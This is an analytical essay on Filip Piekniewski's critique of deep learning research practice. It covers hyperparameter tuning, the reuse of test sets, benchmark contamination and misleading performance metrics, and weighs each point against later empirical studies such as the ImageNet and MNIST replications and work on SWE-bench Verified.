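# Filip Piekniewski's critique of deep learning research practice and benchmark culture

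## Piekniewski's posts and the slot-machine argument about tuning

Filip Piekniewski is a computer vision researcher whose blog posts from 2016 to 2018 argued that much of the reported progress in deep learning came from how researchers ran and scored their experiments. In *Who am I?*, he traces his path from Toruń in Poland through a doctorate at Warsaw University to Brain Corporation, a San Diego robotics company he joined in early 2010. By June 2018, when he appeared on Data Science at Home's *Get ready for AI winter*, he was at Koh Young Research America.

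Piekniewski opened his blog in April 2016. In *Introduction* (Piekniewski, 2016), he promised the view of someone who has to make learning algorithms work on a physical device. He went on to write about tuning, performance measures and self-driving cars, and in *AI winter is well on its way* (Piekniewski, 2018) he predicted that enthusiasm for the field would collapse.

Piekniewski, Laurent and colleagues (2016) proposed a rival approach, the Predictive Vision Model (PVM), in *Unsupervised Learning from Continuous Video in a Scalable Predictive Recurrent Network*. The PVM learns by predicting the next input from video. They tested it on tracking objects in moving-camera footage and reported that it matched or beat the best existing trackers. Piekniewski said the PVM worked from the start without "outrageous" tuning, so his complaint about tuning was partly a case for his own design.

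Piekniewski's complaint is about a standard research routine. Training adjusts a network's weights until it does well on a set of examples. The researcher also chooses hyperparameters (Piekniewski calls them "meta-parameters"), which are settings such as the number of layers or the learning rate, the size of each adjustment. Tuning means training repeatedly with different hyperparameters and keeping the best version, ideally judged by its score on a separate validation set. The final score comes from a test set, which is kept out of training because a network can overfit, meaning that it fits peculiarities of the data at hand that do not hold for new data. A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models.

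### The slot machine, step by step

In his March 2017 post *The meta-parameter slot machine*, Piekniewski describes how he thinks tuning affects the person doing it. He starts with two ways of modelling. In the first, the modeller knows the equations and has measured the constants, so a computer can calculate the answer. In the second, nobody really understands the system, but the modeller can still change settings and run simulations until something works. He calls this second way a dangerous path.

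On that path the researcher cannot see how a given hyperparameter affects the result, so he picks a direction more or less at random, starts a run and waits. A laboratory with more computers can do many runs at once, like a gambler playing a row of slot machines. Now and then a run looks promising, quite possibly by chance. Piekniewski compares the effect to email, where one rewarding message among many dull ones keeps people checking the inbox. In tuning, the occasional promising result rewards running more models, and the researcher becomes addicted to it and invents reasons why it is good for science.

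Researchers are also under pressure to publish. A student, postdoc or industrial engineer needs a result from the data in hand, and good results are rare. Piekniewski lists ways people get them anyway: switching to an easier dataset; keeping only a subset where some spurious correlation happens to work; building in assumptions that come from the researcher's head instead of the data; testing a hypothesis repeatedly without a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold for each test to account for the number of tests; and fabricating results. These practices differ greatly in seriousness, and building in assumptions need not be wrong at all. Convolutional networks, which he praises later in the same post, assume that a visual feature means the same thing wherever it appears in the image.

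He describes the resulting paper as one that reports a small gain on a respected dataset, using an algorithm full of arbitrary-looking choices left over from trial and error. Such papers emphasize the measurement more when the idea behind them is weaker.

He argues instead that a good idea should fit into a few short sentences and should not need a dataset to justify it. He thinks back-propagation, the standard method for working out how each weight contributed to an error, meets this test, as do adversarial training and his own PVM. He calls a network with 25 specified layers, five kinds of regularisation and a special learning-rate schedule that does well on one dataset "likely snake oil", unless that dataset is exactly what everybody needs.

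The test has some appeal for deciding what is worth reading, but it is a weak guide to what is true. Piekniewski does not quite keep to it. He calls the convolutional network a good idea because it is simple and because it happens to work for many things, and somebody had to test it on datasets to find out the latter.

### Addiction and arithmetic

The post makes a psychological claim and a statistical one. The psychological claim is that tuning hooks researchers the way gambling does. Piekniewski says some of this comes from introspection, and he adds a popular account of dopamine. He offers no study of researchers at work. The claim may describe some people well, but nothing in the post would persuade readers who don't recognise themselves in it.

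Drummond and Japkowicz had already called statistical benchmarking addictive in *Warning*, though they meant the habit of a whole community, in which authors follow a fixed recipe of measure, datasets and significance test, and reviewers trust it without much thought. They could not agree on a cure, so they wrote the paper as a debate. The "Revision" side wants researchers to learn statistics properly and test more carefully. The "Reform" side thinks extra rigour would help little and wants more exploration and argument, which is closer to Piekniewski's preference for ideas over scores. The Revision side also answers Piekniewski's test of a good idea by arguing that clever insights about how people do a task often turn out not to be the best way for a computer to do it, and that the field finds this out through careful experiments.

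The statistical claim needs no addict. Anyone who scores many models with some noise and reports the highest score will, on average, report too high a number. Suppose a researcher tries 100 hyperparameter settings, all with a true accuracy of exactly 90%, and scores each on 1,000 images. The standard error of one score, in other words its typical distance from the truth, is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 percentage points.

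The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.5 standard errors above the mean. The best setting will therefore score about 92.4%, and the 2.4 points above the mean are all luck. On a thousand fresh images it would score about 90%.

That calculation assumes the settings make independent errors, which overstates the winner's luck. In practice the settings share an architecture, training data and test images, so they tend to fail on the same hard pictures. A test set with many easy images raises all 100 scores together, so only errors that the settings do not share can produce a lucky winner. With independent errors, any two settings would differ on 18% of the images, one right and the other wrong. If they differ on only 5%, the winner's expected gain from luck falls from 2.4 points to about 1.3. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019)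 documents this overlap among image classifiers and shows, in theory and in experiment, that it allows a test set to be reused more before its scores become unreliable.

Automated tuning can mislead in the same way as tuning by hand. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied software that searches for the prompt that gets the best results from a language model, and called the problem the winner's curse. They distinguish the winning prompt's score from the performance to expect on fresh data if one repeated the search with the same budget and used whatever prompt it returned. In their experiments on MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark, the winning score could overstate performance enough to change the decision whether to use the tuned version.

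### What happened when others retuned the baselines

Within months of the post, two groups checked how much of the published progress remained when models were tuned equally. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, used the same automatic tuner on the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s, and two newer designs that had reportedly beaten it: the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, an architecture produced by an automated search. They measured perplexity, which is roughly a model's uncertainty about the next word, so lower is better. The results for models of about 24 to 28 million weights on the Penn Treebank, a small standard text collection, were as follows.

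| Architecture | Best earlier published perplexity at this size | After equal tuning by Melis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent Highway Network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the older design, moved from last place to first. It also beat a NAS model twice its size, which had scored 62.4. The ranking was the same on a second text dataset. On a third, where the group trained the models only briefly, the LSTM and the Highway Network scored almost the same.

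This supports Piekniewski, but through a different mechanism from the luck in his slot-machine argument. Melis and colleagues retrained models with their best settings from new random starting points to check whether the tuner had just found lucky runs. The winning runs beat the average rerun by only about one standard deviation, or around 0.4 perplexity, which is far too little to explain gaps of several points. They attribute the gaps to unequal effort, since inventors tune a new design thoroughly while developing it but leave the baseline with whatever settings it already had.

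Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, did the same for image generators. They compared seven kinds of generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones, and added an older type of generator for reference. They tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each model on each of four datasets, then retrained the model with the best setting 50 times. Most models could reach similar scores with enough tuning, and a "bad" model with a large budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. The group concluded that papers should report the distribution of scores for a stated budget, because the best score alone means little.

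Some of the "similar" results were far apart. On celebrity photographs, a variant called WGAN GP averaged 30.0 on the study's distance measure (lower is better), while the standard GAN averaged 55.0. On handwritten digits, the standard GAN did better, with 6.8 against 20.3 for WGAN GP. The study undermines the claim that one variant is better in general.

Unequal tuning persists. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, reviewed 64 papers on variants of LoRA, a method of adapting a large language model by training a few small added matrices, and found that 46 gave results at a single fixed learning rate. The best rate differs between variants, in one case by a factor of ten, so a shared rate favours whichever method it happens to suit. When the group tuned the rate for each method, nine variants and plain LoRA all peaked within 1 to 2% of one another. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025),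 in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that some newer optimizers, the algorithms that adjust the weights during training, kept an advantage over the standard AdamW after careful tuning, but a much smaller one than claimed. Earlier work had reported that they were 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Against a well-tuned AdamW, they were 1.4 times as fast for small models and 1.1 times as fast for models of 1.2 billion weights.

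### Luck on small tests and private leaderboards

The best recent evidence on the effect of luck alone comes from mathematical reasoning. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine open models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which fixes a model's random choices as it writes an answer. On two popular competition tests, the scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The tests are tiny. AIME'24 has 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points.

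The group then re-scored published models under uniform conditions, with ten seeds for the small tests. Their main comparison was between DeepSeek-R1-Distill, a model with 1.5 billion weights, and descendants trained from it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The starting model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8. Open-RS1 averaged 28.9%, although the makers of its family of models had reported gains of 10 to 15%. The group credits only one of the descendants they tried with robust gains: DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0%.

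Someone who ran the unchanged starting model ten times and reported only the best run would expect a score of about 36%, higher than the ten-run averages of all but two of the models derived from it. Hochlehnert and colleagues do not show that anyone did this, and a single unlucky baseline run would also make a new method look better than it is.

Some gains remained after re-scoring. Both reinforcement learning on models without earlier reasoning training and supervised fine-tuning gave significant gains. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on worked solutions from stronger models, raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME'24 from 12.3% to 30.5%, and the gains carried over to the following year's questions.

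In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a website that rates chatbots by having users compare two anonymous answers and vote. Drawing on 2 million contests and 243 models, they found that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the one they liked. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. To measure the advantage this gives, the group entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

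LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. Both sides have an interest, since LMArena runs the site and many of the critics work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena correctly points out that the ratings of the identical copies lie within each other's margins of error. This does not answer the objection, because a margin of error describes a single score, not the higher of two scores selected by a company.

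LMArena has the stronger case on the size of the bias. The result of the simulation by Singh and colleagues depends on how much they let the imaginary versions vary, and they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena puts the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also notes that new votes after release gradually remove the bias, a correction that a fixed test set doesn't get.

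### What tuning finds besides luck

LMArena's other reply, that trying many versions is also how a developer finds the one that really is better, applies to tuning in general. This was impossible in the example of the 100 settings because all of them were equally good. If their true accuracies instead varied with a standard deviation of 0.95 points, the same as the noise, the best score would be about 3.4 points above the average, and half of that lead would be real. If the settings were scored on 10,000 images instead of 1,000, about nine tenths of the lead would be real. How much of the gain from tuning is real therefore depends on the size of the true differences relative to the noise, which Piekniewski does not estimate in his post.

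Noise can also hide a good idea. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes tests of Canon layers, a small addition that mixes information between neighbouring words. At the scale academic laboratories can afford, the benefit was too small to distinguish from the variation between random seeds. In much longer training runs, with models of 1.3 to 8 billion weights and everything else matched, the worst model with Canon layers beat the best one without them in all four settings.

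Trial and error can also change a model's design, not only its settings. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), AI agents tried to improve on 20 published scientific models, ten of which already had tuned settings. The agents proposed changes, ran them and looked at the score, much as Piekniewski's gambler does, but most of their gains came from new designs. When the experimenters restricted the same agent to hyperparameters, with the same computing budget, it recovered only a small fraction of the gain it had made when free to change the model itself.

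Piekniewski ends the post by granting that everyone has to enter the "optimization casino" of tuning once in a while. He asks only that researchers know how it deceives them and leave in time. He wrote a follow-up, *The complexity of simplicity*, after rereading the post and some papers that readers had sent him. In it he concedes that his test of a good idea, which favours the simplest model that works, inherently conflicts with his view that anything as capable as a brain would have to be very complex and have a great many parameters.

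## Reusing the same test data

Six months after the slot-machine post, Piekniewski turned to the test set itself. In *The paradox of reproducibility in statistical research* (September 2017), he argues that machine learning cannot have both repeatable results and fair tests:

1. Science requires that other people can reproduce a result.
2. Machine learning meets this requirement with fixed datasets. Anyone can download MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, run a published method on it and get the published score.
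3. What matters in practice is how a model does on new examples, so a fair test needs data that neither the algorithm nor the researcher has seen.
4. A fixed test set stops meeting that condition once people start using it. A repeatable score is therefore not a fair test, and a fair test, which needs a new random sample, is not repeatable.

He calls repeated evaluation on the same data "statistically illegal" and concludes that almost all results on the standard datasets lack statistical significance.

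The argument doesn't distinguish between two meanings of "reproduce". The word can mean rerunning the same computation and getting the same number, or drawing a new sample and getting a compatible estimate, as when a second opinion poll's result falls within the first one's margin of error. Piekniewski comes close to making this distinction himself when he writes that what others can reproduce is a statement that performance lies, with some probability, in some interval. The distinction largely resolves the paradox, leaving the factual question of how much scores on heavily used test sets differ from scores on new data.

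He thought his colleagues were unaware of the problem. At the closing banquet of ICML 2017, a large machine learning conference, he bet two Australian dollars that people approached at random would never have heard of the "multiple hypothesis testing problem", and won. He doesn't say how many people he asked. The warning dates back to at least 1973, when a book on pattern recognition, quoted in the textbook chapter *Datasets*, cautioned against "training on the testing data".

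Piekniewski ends the post by conceding that these "illegal" evaluations often reflect real performance. He accepts that the deep networks that won on ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, really are better than their older rivals, and that competitions with secret test data are good enough for many purposes. His remaining objection is to people who treat the scores as unquestionable.

### Twenty numbers and a false rule

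To show the danger of reusing test data, Piekniewski draws 20 random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest is about 1.72, so the rule "no value exceeds 2.0" fits all of them. Splitting the 20 numbers into training and test sets never shows that the rule is false, however often he reshuffles them, because none of them exceeds 2.0. He then draws 20 more, and two of those do.

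His first sample was not unusual. A single number stays below 2.0 with probability 0.977, so all 20 do so with probability

0.977²⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Someone who wrote the rule down in advance and tested it once, on 20 new numbers, would still be fooled 63% of the time. This is because the sample is small, not because the data is reused. With 1,000 numbers, the chance of being fooled is about one in ten billion. The false rule is also right about the next number 97.7% of the time.

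He would be reusing the test set if he chose the rule by looking at the test numbers. Suppose he set the limit at the largest of the 20. The rule could not fail on those 20, but the largest of the next 20 would exceed the limit half the time. The same is true for two samples of a million numbers each.

Distribution shift is a different problem. If the source's mean drifts from 0 to 1, about 16% of new values will exceed 2.0, and no test on the old source would have revealed this in advance, however large and fresh the sample. Piekniewski had argued this point separately in March 2017, in *Give me a dataset to train, and I shall move the world*. He wrote that diseases evolve and people's habits change, so a dataset is a snapshot that may go out of date. He added that some quantities have such frequent extremes that a long calm record is little help in predicting what comes next.

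The September post treats all of this as one criticism. Its example is the "proverbial" model that scores 99% on MNIST and fails on any new sample of digits. A test set that is too small, too much reuse of it, or a change in the digits could each produce such a model. A larger test set fixes only the first problem, and a fresh sample from the same source does not address a change in the digits.

### How quickly reuse spoils a test set

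Piekniewski claims that every hypothesis test on the same data reduces statistical significance "quite drastically". Trying many hypotheses on the same data, known as multiple testing, lets some succeed by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, a researcher who tests 20 worthless and unrelated ideas has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. For 20 tests, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by 20, to 0.25%, which reduces the chance of any false success to 5% or less. "Drastically" is fair for borderline results, because a finding that only just passed at 5% falls far short of the corrected threshold.

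It is not fair for large differences, because the margin of error grows very slowly with the number of tests. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a score on n independent test images is likely to stray from the true accuracy. The union bound, which rests on the same reasoning as Bonferroni's correction, adds up the risk over k models. Together they guarantee, with 95% confidence, that all k scores lie within

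√( ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n )

of the truth. For 10,000 images, that is 1.4 percentage points for one model, 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. Hoeffding's inequality is also cautious. With a sharper calculation, *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* finds that 50,000 images, the size of the ImageNet set most papers report on, are enough to score 257,397 models of typical accuracy to within one point each.

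These guarantees assume that researchers fix all the models before seeing any scores. In practice, they look at the scores and then design the next model, and this adaptive choice can inflate scores far more. In a task with two equally common classes, 10,000 test images and 1,000 models that guess at random, the luckiest model will score about 51.6%. But a researcher who sees every score can reverse the answers of each model that scored below 50% and then take a majority vote of all 1,000 on each image. After the reversals, the models match the correct labels of these test images more often than chance, by about 0.4 percentage points on average, and the vote combines those small advantages into a score of about 60%. On new images it would score 50%. With k models and n test images, the bias from this kind of strategy can grow in proportion to √(k/n), whereas the error for models fixed in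 advance grows only as √(log k / n).

Nobody designs image classifiers quite like this, though combining the models that scored highest on the test set is a milder version of it. Depending on how researchers behave, the theory is consistent with Piekniewski being right about a serious problem or being mostly wrong.

### New photographs and recovered digits

Two groups checked widely used test sets against new data. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected new images for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in ten classes. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, recovered 50,000 MNIST test digits that the dataset's creators had prepared but never released. Some of the accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

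| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | New data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best network tested | 98.4 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG, a standard convolutional network | 93.0 | 84.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, a method older than deep networks | 85.6 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet | Best network tested | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, the 2012 winner | 56.5 | 44.0 |
| MNIST | Best model tested | 99.76 | 99.68 |
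| MNIST | LeNet-5, a 1990s convolutional network | 99.18 | 98.92 |
| MNIST | Nearest neighbours | 97.05 | 96.81 |

Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures as closely as they could, taking the CIFAR-10 images from the same larger collection and the ImageNet photographs from the same website and period, and giving their labellers the original instructions. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. They divide the fall into three parts, which correspond to the three problems in Piekniewski's example: overfitting through reuse, a difference between the old and new images, and chance variation from using a finite sample, which accounts for about one percentage point at most.

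Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and for ImageNet the figure was about 1.1. The order of the models hardly changed. If reuse were the main cause, the later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because researchers had by then spent longer refining designs against the old ones.

The choice of images, however, had a large effect on accuracy. Recht and colleagues built three ImageNet test sets from one pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying only how often labellers had to pick an image as an example of its class for it to be included. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set for the photographs labellers picked most often, but 11.8 points lower for the set that best matched the original's selection frequencies. The drop on the matched set remained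 unexplained. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that test-set reuse might have lowered every model's accuracy on the new images by about the same amount, which their comparison could not detect.

Yadav and Bottou had much better control over the data. In the 1990s the makers of MNIST prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000. The other 50,000 came from the same process but had not been used in 25 years of experiments. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them from the original scans, using an old description and some surviving code, and checked their method by reproducing the published training digits almost pixel for pixel.

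Every model did slightly worse on the recovered digits, but the ranking was almost unchanged. Reuse may not explain all of the drop. Every model was tested on the same two sets of digits, so if the familiar 10,000 were a little easier, all of the scores would fall together. The nearest-neighbours method, which labels a digit by comparing it with the most similar training digits, has very little to tune, yet it lost about as much as LeNet-5.

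Networks that scored about 99% on the old digits scored about the same on new ones from the same source, but they could still fail on digits from another source. Yadav and Bottou found that the official MNIST images are half a pixel off centre, and that networks trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the official test set. Piekniewski's example illustrates the risk of distribution shift better than the risk of reusing test data.

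### Evidence from Kaggle

Neither study covered much beyond image classification. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 classification contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries. Kaggle splits the test data at random into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout, and a private part that decides the winner. Because the random split removes distribution shift, reuse is the most likely cause if entries do much better on the public part than on the private one.

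In the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, public and private scores agreed closely. One contest with 35,247 entries showed no large effect. In the four largest contests, the top tenth of entries, which should be the most overfitted, had gaps between public and private scores of about one point at most. Five contests had bigger average gaps, but one had a split that was not truly random, and the other four had very little independent test data. One of those four used a public test set of 90 examples, and another drew all its data from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

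They did find traces of overfitting. Gaps too large to be chance under their idealised model were more common than expected, especially among the top entries, though with huge test sets even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Kaggle contestants also know that hidden data will decide the prize, which gives them a reason to avoid overfitting that researchers writing papers may not have.

Piekniewski mentions that the order of competition winners often changes when the secret scores come out. Roelofs and colleagues point out that this can happen without overfitting, because a little noise can change the order when many entries are nearly tied.

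Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Learning Yet?*, reviewed the later evidence and found the same pattern for a reading-comprehension benchmark and for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. They caution that most of the studies concern classification and that reusing test data may do more harm in tasks with numerical answers. Repeatedly using validation data within a single project can also be harmful. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best settings and found signs of harm in about 40% of runs.

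### Why the order survived

Yadav and Bottou offer a simple reason why comparisons between models stay reliable longer than individual scores when a test set is reused. Suppose model A misclassifies 200 of 10,000 digits and model B misclassifies 170. After a Bonferroni correction for just 50 experiments, A's error rate is 2% plus or minus 0.5 points, which is too imprecise to distinguish it from B's 1.7%. But the two models are tested on the same digits and make mostly the same mistakes. If B corrects 40 of A's errors and adds 10 of its own, only those 50 digits matter to the comparison, and a split of 40 to 10 is very unlikely by chance. The conclusion that B is better would hold at 95% confidence even after correcting for 4,545 such comparisons.

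The same arithmetic shows that tiny gains can be due to chance. If B corrects 30 errors and adds 20, it leads by 0.1 points, but 50 tosses of a fair coin give at least 30 heads about one time in ten. That gain would not be convincing on a new test set, let alone one that thousands of people have used.

Harder images can also lower all the scores without changing their order. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which each image has a difficulty and each classifier a skill, s. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classifier's accuracy is

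Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Raising μ hurts every classifier and reorders none. Lowering the quantity inside Φ by 0.45 reproduces all three CIFAR-10 rows in the table to within about 0.2 points. On this account the newer networks fell less because they were closer to 100%, where a given increase in difficulty costs fewer points. They need not have been any sturdier, but they show no sign of having overfitted more either.

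Publishing habits may help too. *Datasets* describes the Ladder algorithm, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt devised for competitions. The organiser announces a new score only if it beats the best so far by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. Contestants learn too little from their failures to use anything like the voting trick, and Blum and Hardt proved that the best announced score stays accurate. A field that publishes only clear improvements works somewhat like this, although researchers with a public test set see all of their own failures.

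### Answers in the training data

The reassuring studies mostly concern models trained on a fixed and known collection of examples, but even such a collection can contain copies of test data. Liao and colleagues cite work on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10, in which 10% of the test images had duplicates in the training set. Removing the duplicates lowered performance by as much as 14% in relative terms.

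Language models train on text and code from much of the public web, including pages that contain benchmarks and their solutions. Test questions or answers can therefore end up in the training data, which is called contamination. A researcher who reuses a test set learns only a score each time, but a contaminated model has already trained on test material, so its score can be misleading the first time anyone runs the test.

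SWE-bench Verified is the best-known benchmark damaged this way. It has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and a model must change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI produced this version of the benchmark in 2024, but in February 2026 its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to prompt three other models for anything they had memorized about the tasks: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that its prompts had not revealed too much.

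GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter with a specific name that the task description did not explicitly mention, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. This is good evidence of exposure, but OpenAI does not estimate how many points exposure added to any model's score.

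OpenAI's engineers also audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that an earlier model had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, and the leading model had already reached 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research group, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, having earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%. Epoch AI deletes each project's later history before a test so that a model cannot look up the human fix, but this doesn't help if the model saw the fix in training.

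Contamination can also distort the rankings of language models, which reusing test data did not do on ImageNet. Image classifiers on ImageNet generally trained on the same pictures, but each language-model developer chooses its own data, so one model may have trained on many more of the test answers than another. Piekniewski's requirement that test data be new to the algorithm has therefore become more important since he wrote his post, which did not discuss contamination.

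OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken as well. It also wants experts to write more tests privately. Such tests can stay out of the training data, but outsiders cannot rerun them, which brings back a practical version of Piekniewski's paradox. Kaggle partly solves this problem by having an organiser keep the answers private and score everyone's entries, but this works only if competitors trust the organiser.

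## Whether a better score means a better system

A score can hold up on new data and still rank the worse system higher if it measures something the user does not need. Piekniewski calls this a "measurement pathology" in *Problems with measuring performance in Machine Learning*, a July 2017 post. His main example is a repeatable score that measures the wrong thing. A bigger or newer test set would not fix this, because it would only make the same measurement more precise.

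In the example, a client asks a laboratory to identify the lemons in a photograph. A student outlines every lemon by hand, and the laboratory scores its algorithms by intersection over union (IoU), a common measure of how well two regions match:

IoU = |L ∩ R| / |L ∪ R|

Here L is the area the student labelled as lemon and R is the area the algorithm marked. Identical regions score 1. An algorithm that marks the whole picture covers every lemon but scores badly, because the union of L and R is then the whole picture.

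Algorithm 1 scores 0.909 and algorithm 2 scores 0.119, so the laboratory publishes the first and throws the second away. Then the client explains that he wanted to count lemons on a tree to estimate the harvest. Algorithm 1 found 39 of the 51 lemons the student labelled. Algorithm 2, which puts a small spot of fixed size inside each lemon it detects, found 47.

IoU counts pixels, so big lemons affect the score more than small ones. Algorithm 1 scored 0.909, so it must have covered at least 90.9% of the lemon area. The 12 lemons it missed are nearly a quarter of the fruit but at most 9.1% of the area, so on average they are less than a third the size of the ones it found. Algorithm 2 would have scored only about 0.13 even with a spot in all 51 lemons.

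Object-detection benchmarks count objects, but a detection usually counts only if its IoU with the labelled object reaches a threshold such as 0.5, so algorithm 2's spots would fail there too. The number of lemons found also isn't quite the right measure for this client. If algorithm 1 found 76% of the lemons on every tree, he could divide its count by 0.76 and get an excellent estimate. He needs to know how much that percentage varies from tree to tree, which he can't learn from one photograph. Piekniewski doesn't discuss this, but it fits his conclusion that finding a good measure is "more an art than a science".

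His second example is a self-driving car on a 100-mile trip, with good weather for 99 miles and rain and fog for the last. One algorithm outlines everything accurately until the fog, then fails and hits a truck. Another draws rough outlines throughout and gets the passenger home. If the first has an IoU of 0.90 for 99 miles and zero for the last, and the second has 0.70 and then 0.60, their averages are 0.89 and 0.70, so the algorithm that crashes scores higher.

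An average score can hide poor performance in bad weather, which a separate score would reveal. But separate scores help only with dangers somebody has thought of, and rare dangers take a long time to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once per million miles, a company must drive it about three million miles without a crash.

A sensible measure can also mislead because of the pictures used in the test. In *The complexity of simplicity*, Piekniewski retells a story he thinks he heard from the vision researcher Simon Thorpe. In the story, a fairly simple program learned to separate photographs with animals from those without, and classified every one correctly. Its makers eventually noticed that all the animal pictures had been taken with telephoto lenses, which leave the centre sharp and blur the background. The program had learned to detect the blur. Piekniewski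 believes the story but could not find a printed source.

He calls this overfitting, but new pictures taken the same way would also have the blur, so a fresh test set from the same photographers would not have revealed the problem. He proposes adding telephoto pictures without animals and wide-angle pictures with them.

### Street videos and drawings of cats

For *Just how close are we to solving vision?* (2016), Piekniewski filmed a street and some office corridors and ran the videos through ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. He reports that the networks often identified the general scene, but many of their labels were absurd. He attributes the "superhuman" ImageNet scores reported in the press to the benchmark's many dog breeds, since a network trained on thousands of labelled dogs can tell a Staffordshire bull terrier from an Irish terrier and most people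 cannot.

The networks could only output ImageNet's labels, which cover few of the things found on a street, so often no label was correct. Piekniewski accepts that a network with suitable categories would do better. However, he displayed only labels to which the network gave at least 20% confidence, and in a second set at least 60%. A network that recognised nothing could have kept its confidence below those thresholds, but these networks exceeded them.

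Piekniewski next tested image classifiers on his own drawings of a cat. He made four sketches, ranging from a few abstract lines to the best he could manage, and a copy of the best one with black and white reversed. His two-year-old daughter recognised even the abstract sketch. ResNet-50 classified the best sketch as a dalmatian with 74% confidence, giving "Egyptian cat" 4%, and classified the reversed copy as a jaguar. Clarifai, a commercial service, returned "cat" for the best sketch, but only as its seventh keyword. He then cut a photograph of a cat into pieces and moved them apart, and ResNet-50 was still 91% confident that it was a tabby. He concluded that for these classifiers, texture is "the only thing they care about".

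Five drawings by one person can show that such mistakes happen, but not how often or why. A line drawing differs from a photograph in many ways besides its lack of texture, and a network might fail on it because it wasn't trained on anything similar. Cutting up the photograph doesn't remove all shape information, since the pieces keep some local shapes, such as an ear or an eye, along with the fur.

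### Texture against shape

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues separated shape from texture by using software to repaint a photograph of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these pictures, using only objects and textures that all four of their networks had recognised separately. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories. The networks classified the same pictures.

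Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. AlexNet did so 42.9% of the time, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Piekniewski was right that these networks favored texture, though they plainly didn't use texture alone.

The study also explains why ImageNet scores had not revealed this. The group tested a network that processes an image only in patches of 9 by 9 pixels, so it cannot use the outline of anything large. The right label was still among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. On a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, which removes texture as a clue, the same design reached only 10.0%, even after training on such pictures. The result matches the earlier blur example, this time with published figures. A network could score fairly well on ImageNet, which was meant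 to test object recognition, by recognising surface textures.

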